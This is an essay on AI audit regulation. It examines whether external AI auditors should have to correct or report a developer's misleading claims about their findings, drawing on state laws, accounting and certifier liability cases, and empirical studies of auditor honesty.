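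The definition does not specify whose employees these must be. An evaluator's staff could argue that they qualify because assessing such risks is their job, but the rest of the section seems to be about the developer's own workers. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights, for instance by posting a notice in the workplace, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for concerns. An evaluator working in the developer's office might have a slightly better claim to protection than one testing a model remotely, but neither could count on it. The Act also leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in force for other employees.

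Even if the argument succeeded, it would protect only individuals. The auditing firm usually signs the confidentiality agreement and stands to lose its fee, its access or a lawsuit. A law meant to let auditors report would have to protect the firm as well as its staff.

Under California's AB 1405, a registered auditor may not prevent its employees from engaging in specified whistleblower activity or retaliate against them for it, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. An employee who exposes a breach by the auditing firm therefore has some protection against that firm, but the rule does not protect the firm against a developer whose misleading filing it reports.

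California's proposal to extend its AI whistleblower protections to contractors suggests that contractors cannot safely assume they are covered now. An outside auditor in any jurisdiction, including the EU, should check whether the law protects people the developer does not employ, and whether it also protects the auditing firm.

British law has a simpler solution. One provision, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires an auditor to inform the designated authorities about certain irregularities if the audited company does not investigate them. Under the same provision, a good-faith disclosure to those authorities does not breach "any contractual or legal restriction". A similar sentence in an AI statute would override a confidentiality clause without treating the auditor's staff as the developer's employees. It could be limited to disclosures to one named agency, so that an auditor could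 not use it to justify going to the press.

### Would developers share less?

A developer may be less open with an auditor that might report it. Noisy withdrawal met the same objection, and it is probably the most serious one here too. The Illinois Act partly addresses this objection by giving the annual auditor a right to the materials it needs. An evaluator that a developer invites voluntarily has no such right, and the developer could shorten the visit, narrow the scope or stop inviting evaluators.

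The duty to report can be designed to give developers less to fear. If the auditor must first raise the problem with the developer, and may report only a material claim that the developer refuses to correct, an honest developer can avoid a report by fixing its filing. If the auditor had to report every suspicion immediately, the developer would have more reason to hide things.

Applying the duty to all auditors also helps, because a developer then cannot punish one evaluator by replacing it with another that promises to stay quiet. If the law covered only registered auditors, developers would have a reason to give the most sensitive work to unregistered evaluators.

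### Secrets and dangerous details

A report to an agency could expose trade secrets or explain how to get a model to help with an attack. If those instructions leaked, people with no connection to the company could be hurt.

Regulators already receive such information in confidence. The SEC does not publish Section 10A reports, because their purpose is to help it investigate. Illinois exempts audit reports from its freedom-of-information law. It also requires its agency to let only people with a specific need to know see reports about models used inside a company.

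These rules reduce the risk of a leak but do not remove it, since officials make mistakes and attackers may target the agency's computers. An auditor should therefore leave out anything the agency does not need. In the invented case, the auditor should tell officials that the safeguards blocked 70% of extended conversations but leave out the conversations that got through, which would be most useful to someone planning an attack.

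### Too many reports, and too few people to read them

Auditors sent only about four reports a year on average under Section 10A up to 2003, even though the law could tempt them to report everything. It penalises them for wilfully failing to report but protects them from private lawsuits over their reports, so silence is riskier than a false alarm. Of the 19 cases that the SEC was no longer just investigating, eight had led to enforcement actions, which is a respectable share for a warning system.

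This is weak evidence for AI, because Section 10A has several filters and financial auditors had decades of standards for deciding what was material. The British trigger, with its repeated "may", would probably produce more reports if AI auditors used it by itself. Requiring the auditor to ask the developer for a correction first would screen out many mistakes, and the law could protect only reports made in good faith.

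Even a few reports are useless if nobody reads them. At the time of GAO's count, the SEC's enforcement division had handled about 600 cases in its latest fiscal year, but a state emergency agency will probably have few people who can judge a dispute over model testing. Under the Illinois Act, officials must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so a report that an auditor submits through the public channel could go unread.

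The number of notices should be manageable. If ten developers each had four auditors, and every auditor sent one notice a year, an agency would receive 40 notices a year, fewer than one a week. Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, which could pay for technical staff. A legislature that imposed a reporting duty should require the agency to acknowledge each notice and record what it did in response. Otherwise an auditor might sacrifice its relationship with a developer to send a notice that the agency doesn't act on before the release.

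### A duty or a permission

Under a permission, the auditor may tell the regulator but does not have to. This lets it consider the circumstances, such as whether the developer is already preparing a correction. A permission also deters auditors from taking difficult clients less than a duty would, because they cannot be penalised for reasonably deciding not to report.

When reporting is optional, the developer knows it and can ask the auditor to wait, hint at future work, or treat a report as disloyal. An auditor with a duty to report can reply that the law gives it no choice. A duty also fits more easily with contracts like OpenAI's, which make an exception for disclosures that the law requires.

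British auditing standards recognise an auditor's "statutory right and duty" to report to regulators, in the words of the subtitle of the FRC's *ISA (UK) 250 Section B* (2025). AI law could make reporting a right in some cases and a duty in others, depending on whose work the misleading claim is about.

- The auditor should have a duty to tell the regulator if its own report is materially wrong and the regulator may be relying on it.
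- It should also have a duty if the developer materially misrepresents the auditor's findings to the regulator and refuses to correct the filing.
- For other misleading claims by the developer, it should have a protected permission.

Requiring an auditor to correct misleading accounts of its own findings would cause few false alarms, but extending that duty to the rest of the company would push the auditor to report things it does not understand. If the auditor is permitted rather than required to report on the rest of the company, it can still speak up when no other outsider knows that a claim is false.

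A stricter legislature could make the third case a duty for auditors with deep access. An AAL-3 auditor spends years inside a developer and has the authority to examine anything, so it has much less excuse for uncertainty than an evaluator who gets three weeks of API access.

### A full report or a bare notice

Section 10A requires the auditor to send the SEC a copy of its report to the board, or a record of the report if it was oral. The SEC can then begin its investigation with the auditor's conclusions. An AI regulator would need similar detail for a complicated claim, such as one about how a developer monitors thousands of agents.

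A bare notice identifies the filing and warns the regulator not to rely on it. It is quick to write, discloses almost nothing and leaves little to dispute, so it is the better first step when officials are about to make a decision. But it helps only if the agency can obtain the evidence. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted audit report, so a developer there might black out the passage that the notice was about.

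The auditor could send a short notice within one business day, and the law could also let the agency request the unredacted passages from either the auditor or the developer.

### The notice in the invented case

Suppose a state had adopted the American deadlines for cases like this one. On Monday 15 March 2027, the evaluator tells the board that it considers the omission of the 70% result to be material and the developer's answers to be inadequate. The developer has until the end of Tuesday to inform the agency and send the evaluator a copy. It does neither, so the evaluator must send the agency its own notice by the end of Wednesday, six days before the planned release, whether or not it resigns.

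The notice could read:

> In its filing of 26 February 2027, the developer told you that our evaluation found its safeguards block 98% of dangerous requests. Please do not rely on that sentence, which gives one test result and omits a less favourable one that we consider material. We asked the developer for a correction on 2 March and wrote to its board committee on 5 March, but it has not amended the filing. We do not allege that it broke the law or its framework. We stand by our full report, which gives both results. Please request an unredacted copy.

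Even this short text reveals that a second, worse result exists. If the statute overrode the evaluator's confidentiality agreement, the evaluator could add that the safeguards blocked 70% of extended conversations, and the agency could act on that figure the same day. If the evaluator had only a contractual right to disown the filing, it might have to remove the third sentence and rely on officials to ask why it disowned the filing.

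## Enforcing the duties

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case had noticed that the developer's filing left out the 70% result, and had kept quiet. Even in California, which has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors as a profession, the main penalty would be removal from a registry. The state would first have to learn of the silence. The developer gained from it and the agency had never seen the test results, so one of the evaluator's own employees would probably have to report it.

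### Removal from California's registry

Under AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency may investigate a registered auditor when it receives a report that the auditor has broken the law, and may obtain the information it reasonably needs to do so. For a violation, it may remove the auditor from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. According to the text reproduced by CalMatters, the agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to cure the violation or contest the removal.

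Removal will be a serious penalty from 2029, when nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without being registered. But a removed evaluator could still do work that doesn't count as a covered audit, and that may include most model testing. The law also sets no fine. If the agency referred a case to the Attorney General, he would have to sue under another law, perhaps the state's unfair competition law.

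The opportunity to cure could let an auditor stay silent until the agency wrote to it, then correct its report and keep its registration. The correction might come months after a decision that relied on the misleading claim. The agency can adopt regulations, so it could specify that a correction cures the violation only if the auditor makes it before anyone has acted on the claim.

The agency would also have to show that the auditor broke a rule by staying silent. AB 1405 has no express duty to correct, and the legislature removed the closest provision. In the 2025 version, that provision banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Even that ban might not have covered an auditor whose report was accurate when signed. Until the agency adopts a correction rule, it would have to argue that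 the silent auditor failed to exercise impartial judgement.

Without such a rule, the auditor's employees are also less likely to come forward. AB 1405 protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe the auditor is breaking the law, and reasonable cause is much easier to show when the law clearly forbids what the auditor did.

The California Board of Accountancy handles enforcement against accountants. If the agency determines that an accountant or accounting firm in good standing has violated AB 1405, it notifies the board, which investigates under its existing procedures and reports back. The board licenses accountants for all of their public practice, so an accounting firm could have much more to lose than a nonprofit that does only AI audits.

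### Loss of IVO status

SB 813 gives the agency a better basis for acting against an IVO that stays silent. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must cover material misrepresentations in audit reports, failure to keep adequate documentation, and any conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. An IVO that knew its report was misleading officials and did nothing would fit that last description, even if the report had been true when written.

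Loss of the designation is a weak penalty compared with the grounds for imposing it. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an IVO. An organisation that lost the designation would be embarrassed and probably lose some business, but it could keep auditing as long as it stayed on the registry. This would change if California adopted its advisers' recommendation to make independent testing compulsory.

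A federal proposal would allow roughly as much enforcement. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would require large developers to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. A federal centre would license the IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences or discipline them in other ways, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

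A government might not be willing to revoke a leading auditor's licence. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. AI auditors are even scarcer, so a regulator might hesitate to remove one of the few organisations able to examine a frontier model, and the auditor would know this. Smaller sanctions, such as a fine or a six-month ban on new clients, would be more believable.

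### Penalties on developers

Most penalties in frontier AI laws apply to developers. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association that opposed the Illinois bill, put its penalties at up to \$3 million, presumably the maximum for repeat violations.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | \$1 million for a first violation; apparently \$3 million for later ones | Presumably the Attorney General, who receives the audit reports |
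| California SB 53 | \$1 million per violation | The Attorney General only |
| New York RAISE Act | \$1 million for a first violation; \$3 million for later ones | The Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

The European penalty could reach €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, whereas a \$1 million penalty is trivial for any company of that size.

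None of these penalties is designed for an auditor that stays silent about a developer's false statement, but they still make the auditor's behaviour important. In Illinois, for example, a dated letter from the auditor would be evidence against a developer that repeated a misleading statement and then claimed good faith. If the auditor writes nothing, the developer can say that nobody told it the statement was misleading.

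### Who can sue over a misleading report

People who relied on an auditor's report may be able to sue for their losses, but American courts have limited such claims since *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 decision of New York's highest court. The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies for the company to show to lenders and others. The accounts showed a net worth of more than \$1 million, although the company was insolvent. Relying on the accounts, Ultramares lent the company money, lost it, and sued the accountants.

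Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim. He reasoned that if accountants had to compensate every stranger who relied on a careless mistake, they would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". However, he sent the fraud claim back for a new trial, because an accountant who certifies something without genuinely believing it can be liable even to strangers.

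Courts have since allowed some claims for carelessness. In California, under *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), an auditor can be liable for negligent misrepresentation to the specific people or limited group it meant the report to influence. For example, an evaluator might write a report on a model's reliability knowing the developer will use it to win a contract with a particular hospital group. If the report is carelessly wrong and the hospitals lose money, they may have a claim, but a start-up that found the report online probably would not.

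An auditor that knowingly leaves a wrong report in circulation is more exposed to liability than a careless one, because the limits in *Ultramares* protect against claims for negligence, not fraud. *Fischer v. Kletz*, the Yale Express case, applied similar reasoning to auditors who stay silent. But the court found no duty to disclose errors in figures that the accountants had never certified. The evaluator in the invented case might therefore escape liability, because its own report was accurate and the developer wrote the misleading sentence.

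It is also difficult to find someone who both relied on the sentence and suffered a loss. The state agency relied on it but lost no money. If criminals later used the model in an attack, the victims would have suffered harm, but they would never have read the filing or the evaluator's report.

### The breast-implant case against TÜV Rheinland

French courts have made a certifier pay people in a similar position. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess them, as European law required. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with a cheap industrial gel instead of the approved one, and many of the implants ruptured or leaked. The certificate gave them the European safety mark, which allowed PIP to sell them in more than 60 countries, according to EFE.

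TÜV argued that it was a victim too. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland says that it had to verify PIP's procedures, not test the finished implants, and that PIP systematically concealed any sign of other raw materials. TÜV suspended the certificates when the fraud came to light in March 2010 and filed a criminal complaint. The courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV.

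In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union left the conditions of a certifier's liability to national law. Taylor Wessing (2017) thought this might produce more uncertainty, since each country applies its own rules. Jones Day (2019) explains that the court also required a certifier to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties when it has evidence that a device may not comply. The case against TÜV then depended on whether it had such evidence.

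TÜV's French subcontractor had said it checked PIP's records of raw materials. Those records listed far too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP was selling. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault by TÜV in 2015, but in February 2021 it ruled that TÜV should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy", according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) called this the first time an appeal court had held TÜV liable in the affair. Three months later, the Paris appeal court dismissed the claims of many other plaintiffs (TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021)).

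France's highest civil court held in May 2023 that a certifier with signs that a device does not comply must examine the devices, check the manufacturer's purchase records or visit without warning (Cour de cassation (2023)). According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, the judges said TÜV had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance" (translated from French).

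In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation (2023) also considered when TÜV's liability began. An appeal court had blamed TÜV for certifying PIP's implants from April 2001. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory because the same appeal court had accepted that the fraud started at the end of 2002 and that TÜV should have spotted the discrepancy at an audit in November 2004. This suggests that how much an AI auditor owes could depend on when it received the document that revealed the problem.

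The litigation has been slow. In January 2026, almost 16 years after the fraud came to light, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each of 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 in final compensation. Until then, French courts had awarded only advances. The women's lawyer expected a series of similar decisions over the next two years.

The PIP implant case has limited application to AI auditors. TÜV had a role defined by European law, and PIP needed TÜV's certificate to sell the implants, while most frontier AI auditors have no comparable role. The harm was also physical, and courts are generally more willing to compensate injuries than financial losses. Still, the reasoning would apply well to an auditor with deep access. If the auditor had monitoring logs showing that a safeguard was often switched off, it could not easily defend itself by saying it was hired only to review the developer's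 written procedures.

### FTX's auditor

A financial regulator can act faster than private plaintiffs and does not have to prove that anyone relied on the audit report. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and by September 2024 its former auditor, Prager Metis, had agreed to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The SEC (2024) alleged that Prager issued two audit reports between February 2021 and April 2022 that falsely claimed to comply with generally accepted auditing standards. It also alleged that Prager had not properly assessed whether it had the competence and resources to audit FTX and, most significantly, had failed to understand the extra risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda Research, a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled. The partner in charge "fundamentally did not understand FTX", according to the complaint quoted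 in Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay \$1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations*. CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) reports that some of the audit's working papers apparently went unreviewed.

The SEC charged Prager with negligence-based fraud under sections 17(a)(2) and (a)(3) of the Securities Act (SEC (2024)). Prager neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to pay \$745,000, hire an independent consultant to review its quality controls and accept limits on taking new audit clients. FTX had defrauded investors of billions of dollars, and Scholl cites the fine as an example of a penalty too small to matter, though the limits on new clients may have hurt Prager more.

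The SEC could bring its case against Prager by alleging that the firm had made a false statement about its own audit, without showing that it knew about the fraud at FTX. An AI regulator could bring a similar case if auditors had to state in every report which standards they followed. AB 1405 already requires a signed statement that the audit complied with the Act. If the agency added a correction rule, the state could use these statements as evidence against an auditor that signed one each year while leaving an earlier false report in circulation.

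### Audits in court, and a safe harbour for auditors

Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm they claim an AI system caused, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The 2025 version of the bill was far more generous to developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have given them a rebuttable presumption against liability for a certified model.

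The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, opposed the clause. In a letter to the bill's author, it argued that the bill does not specify who identifies a standard or how, and that companies may feel forced to buy audits as a defence (Business Software Alliance, 2026). The group wanted the law to state that the absence of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence.

The clause does not address lawsuits against the auditor. It could still encourage corrections, because when a developer relies on an audit in court, the other side has reason to ask whether the auditor still stands by it. It could also make developers fight corrections harder, since a retracted audit would help them much less at trial. Under the Act, nobody is liable solely for failing to comply with a standard adopted under it, so a correction rule adopted as one of these standards would not automatically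 let victims sue an auditor that ignored it.

Heavy liability could also drive good auditors away. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less money than developers and may decline to examine the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most useful. Illinois defines a catastrophe partly as property damage of over \$1 billion, which is about 14 times the funding commitments that METR announced in August 2026. If a court ordered an evaluator of that size to pay for such a disaster, the victims would recover only a small part of their losses. Auditors also fear lawsuits from developers that dispute an unfavourable finding.

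Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. To qualify, auditors would have to follow established best practices, disclose problems responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. The protection would also stop a developer from suspending an evaluator's account for legitimate testing. It should not be a blanket immunity or leave victims unable to sue either the developer or the auditor.

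A legislature could make correction one of the conditions for protecting evaluators from liability. An evaluator that published an honest mistake would keep its protection if it corrected the mistake promptly after discovering it, and lose that protection if it knowingly left the mistake uncorrected. Evaluators would then risk less by admitting an error than by hiding it, whereas liability usually has the opposite effect.

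Developers could offer some of this protection by contract, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that they commit not to retaliate against researchers who find vulnerabilities. But a developer should not promise to cover its auditor's legal costs and damages. The SEC has held since at least 1982 that such indemnities impair an accountant's independence, according to Thomson Reuters' *Securities regulator charges accounting firm Prager Metis with widespread auditor violations*. Prager paid about \$1.2 million to settle a separate case over indemnity clauses in more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations. An auditor whose client has agreed to cover these costs has less to fear from leaving a false report uncorrected.

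### An auditor of auditors

Government agencies may lack the staff to judge technical disputes between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A government would approve the body's standards, which would give it legitimacy. The body could compete for experts by paying more than the civil service. It would accredit auditors, check their work, fine them or revoke their accreditation, and refer serious violations to other authorities. Many of its board members would come from outside AI and auditing, to keep it from serving the industries it oversees. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove the board.

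The proposed accreditation programme would have a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. A duty to correct would fit in the basic level because it applies to every speciality.

The body could inspect an auditor by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, which would catch careless testing. In the invented case, a second evaluator that ran 200 extended conversations would get a result close to 70%, if the developer had kept the old model and its safeguards. But the first evaluator had reported that figure accurately. An inspector would have to read the first evaluator's files to learn that it later saw the developer's filing and kept quiet, because a repeat test could not reveal this.

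### The objection that no standards exist

Industry groups argue that it is too early to enforce anything. NetChoice told Illinois legislators in May 2026 that frontier model audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, so the bill would require companies to buy something that does not exist. It also argued that nobody could audit compliance with terms as vague as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, although they would have to pay for the audits.

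The Business Software Alliance made a narrower objection in California. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The state might therefore lend its authority to organisations of very different quality. The alliance would prefer to build on international standards and accreditation. The criticism of the statute is fair, although the agency could put such requirements in its criteria.

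The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-member commission proposed in an earlier draft of SB 813 could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The legislature dropped the commission in August. The Chamber and three technology associations had also opposed AB 1405. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked rules for auditors' professional conduct. They wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, and to keep clients' information confidential unless the law required disclosure.

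These objections are strong against rules that judge the quality of a test. Experts disagree about how to measure a model's autonomy or how hard to attack its safeguards, and an inspector should not punish an evaluator for choosing one respectable method over another. The objections are much weaker against a duty of candour, because an inspector doesn't need a theory of AI safety to see that a filing quotes only the better of a report's two results. The Chamber's own demand for consequences supports such a duty, and its exception for legally compelled disclosures allows a duty to tell the regulator.

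Enforcement still requires some technical judgement, because an auditor has to correct only what is material. Officials would clearly care about 70% when the developer's framework requires 95%. It would be harder to decide whether METR's March 2026 revision of up to 20% was material to a particular regulator. An enforcer could start with cases where the misleading sentence contradicts the auditor's own published finding, and leave harder cases until the profession has settled more of its standards.

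### Proving what the evaluator knew

In the version of the hypothetical case where the evaluator stays silent, an employee tells the state in June 2027 that the evaluator ignored a misleading filing. The evaluator says it never noticed the problem. An inspector would have to prove that the evaluator knew its own result, received the filing, saw that the two differed and decided to do nothing.

| Record in the evaluator's files | What it helps to prove | What the evaluator might answer |
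|---|---|---|
| Test logs and the final report, showing 140 of 200 extended conversations blocked | It knew about the 70% result | Nothing plausible |
| An email of 1 March with the developer's filing attached | It had the misleading sentence | Nobody opened the attachment |
| A log showing that the project leader opened the filing and rechecked a sample of the conversations that afternoon | Someone compared the filing with the results | The recheck was routine |
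| An internal message reading "they left out the 70%" | It knew the sentence was incomplete | The writer was junior and told nobody senior |
| An unsent letter to the developer, or a note that complaining could cost the next contract | It thought the omission mattered and chose silence | The managers honestly decided that it was immaterial |

The order of events might settle the case, though no single record is likely to. If the project leader opened the filing at two o'clock, reran the conversations at three and received an email about renewing the contract at four, the claim that nobody noticed is very hard to believe. The inspector should also interview the project leader and ask the developer for its copies of the correspondence, in case the evaluator has deleted anything.

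How much the inspector has to prove depends on the rule. If the duty requires actual knowledge, the message or the unsent letter may be essential. If it requires only reason to believe, the report and proof that someone read the filing should be enough. The inspector has the least to prove if the evaluator must check every statement that cites its work, because the email of 1 March then shows that the duty had begun. That rule would also cover an evaluator that used an AI agent to sort its incoming mail and never read the agent's warning.

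California's retention rule would preserve only part of this evidence. Registered auditors must keep, for at least 10 years, what they gave the developer and the documents that support their results. The rule clearly covers the test logs and the report. It probably doesn't cover the developer's filing, the internal message or the unsent letter, since the evaluator neither gave them to the developer nor used them to reach its results. An auditor could lawfully delete the most revealing records within weeks.

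A correction rule should therefore require auditors to keep every statement they receive that cites their work, and a short record of what they decided about it. Otherwise a cautious lawyer might advise the staff to put nothing in writing. For the filing of 26 February, the evaluator would need to record only the date it arrived, whether the sentence matched the report, whether any difference was material and why, and what the evaluator did next. If the evaluator had honestly judged the omission immaterial, this entry would be its best defence. If it had made no entry, the inspector could penalise the missing record without proving what anyone knew.

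## Evidence on whether such duties make auditors more truthful

None of the three state laws enacted in 2026 expressly requires AI auditors to correct misleading claims, so researchers cannot yet measure how auditors behave under such a state-law duty. The closest evidence comes from auditors of factories, company accounts and, in one disputed case, a dam.

### The Gujarat pollution experiment

A court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and how they were paid, then measured whether the auditors' reports became more accurate (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

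Under the ordinary system, each highly polluting plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors worked with very little oversight, although they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (\$480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the samples.

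The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
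- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the ordinary system, where auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare both sets of audit reports with independent measurements.

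| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Many auditors seem to have written down a number that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The reforms did not completely stop this, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far more readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the colleges found.

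In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own readings across the two years and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. So the improvement does not come from the reformed system attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mainly penalized extreme violations. Plants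 that exceeded a limit by less than half seldom received a closure warning or had their electricity cut off, but plants at more than ten times the limit faced one of these penalties in over 70% of cases.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost \$1,300 per plant and produced benefits of \$7,300, relying mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does. They warned that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

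### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

The experiment did not test a duty to correct, because the reforms did not require auditors to revise an old report, challenge a plant's own statements or resign. The reforms were also introduced together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. Two comparisons that were not randomised provide weaker evidence. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after a college had checked one of their plants.

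The ordinary system already threatened inaccurate auditors with the loss of their certification, but they filed false reports anyway, presumably because they did not expect anyone to check. An AI correction rule could fail in the same way if the agency adopted it and then waited for complaints.

Checking audits was easier in Gujarat than it would be for AI. The colleges could return to the same chimney ten days later, use the same standard method and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, and evaluators still disagree about how to measure some dangerous abilities. A regulator could solve the first problem by requiring developers to keep the tested version, with its safeguards, long enough for a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests. Jefferson Public Radio reports a less demanding suggestion from Caroline Siegel-Singh of the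 Federation of American Scientists, that evaluators share their results so others can judge the quality of the work. Sharing results would expose careless methods but would not show whether an evaluator had invented the results.

Random assignment also works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for several hundred plants. If a state had four qualified evaluators and five developers, each developer would soon get the same evaluator again. Frequent changes would also waste the time evaluators spend learning a developer's models and monitoring. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial audits, where the auditor has to learn the client's books. Assignments of that length would probably suit embedded AI evaluators too.

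The researchers think that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate when there are only a few of them. A false report by METR would attract more attention than one by a little-known laboratory in Surat. But the researchers add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI auditing. Plants cleaned up because an accurate report could lead to their electricity being cut off. The fines in American state AI laws are trivial for a large developer, so even truthful audits may not change its behaviour much.

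### Who brings corporate fraud to light

Financial auditors have had duties to correct and report for decades, so corporate fraud is an obvious place to look for evidence of what such duties achieve. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in detecting fraud, and that detection did not rely on investors, auditors and the SEC, the groups usually expected to catch it.

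An earlier draft by Dyck and colleagues, which covered companies with more than \$750 million in assets, gives these shares:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Media | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

Other people and organisations revealed the rest of the frauds. The published figures may differ slightly from the draft's, but auditors clearly exposed only a minority, even though they had access to the companies' books. Section 10A was in force for almost the whole period, and auditors sent the SEC only 29 reports under it in more than seven years.

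The sample cannot show how much auditors' duties achieved. Most importantly, it has no comparison group of similar auditors without such duties, who might have exposed 14% of the cases anyway, or only 5%. It also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and it may leave out cases where an auditor persuaded a company to fix its accounts before publishing them.

The finding that many kinds of people expose fraud probably also applies to AI. Dyck and colleagues explain it partly by who has the information and who stands to gain or lose money or reputation by revealing it. An employee who works on a developer's safeguards every day will often know more than an evaluator who visits for six weeks. A law that required auditors to report but did not protect employees would leave out many of the people best placed to notice a false claim.

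The exact shares are less useful for AI because financial fraud often leaves traces with customers, lenders and suppliers, which gives outsiders several chances to find it. A false statement about a model that only the developer's staff use may leave no traces outside the company. Auditors might then expose a larger share of the false claims that come to light, while more of them stay hidden. AI also changes faster. Investors can still sue over a fraud that surfaces after three years, but by then a regulator's decision about one version of a model will no longer matter much.

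### Who pays supply-chain auditors, and who visits

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often want private auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what affects the results of these audits. In a later summary of the study, they put the sample at nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021).

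Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men.

The result on payment agrees with the experience in Gujarat and comes from a much larger, worldwide sample. However, the researchers observed these audits rather than assigning them at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the others, such as by having fewer violations to find. A returning team might report fewer problems because the factory has fixed the old ones, or because the auditors have befriended the managers or stopped noticing familiar faults.

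The payment result is fairly easy to apply to AI, because the conflict of interest is the same and does not depend on how fast the product changes. But AI has no exact equivalent of the buyer. A hospital group or government department that uses a model could pay for an audit, but it would get only part of the benefit and might wait for someone else to pay. A common fund would avoid this problem.

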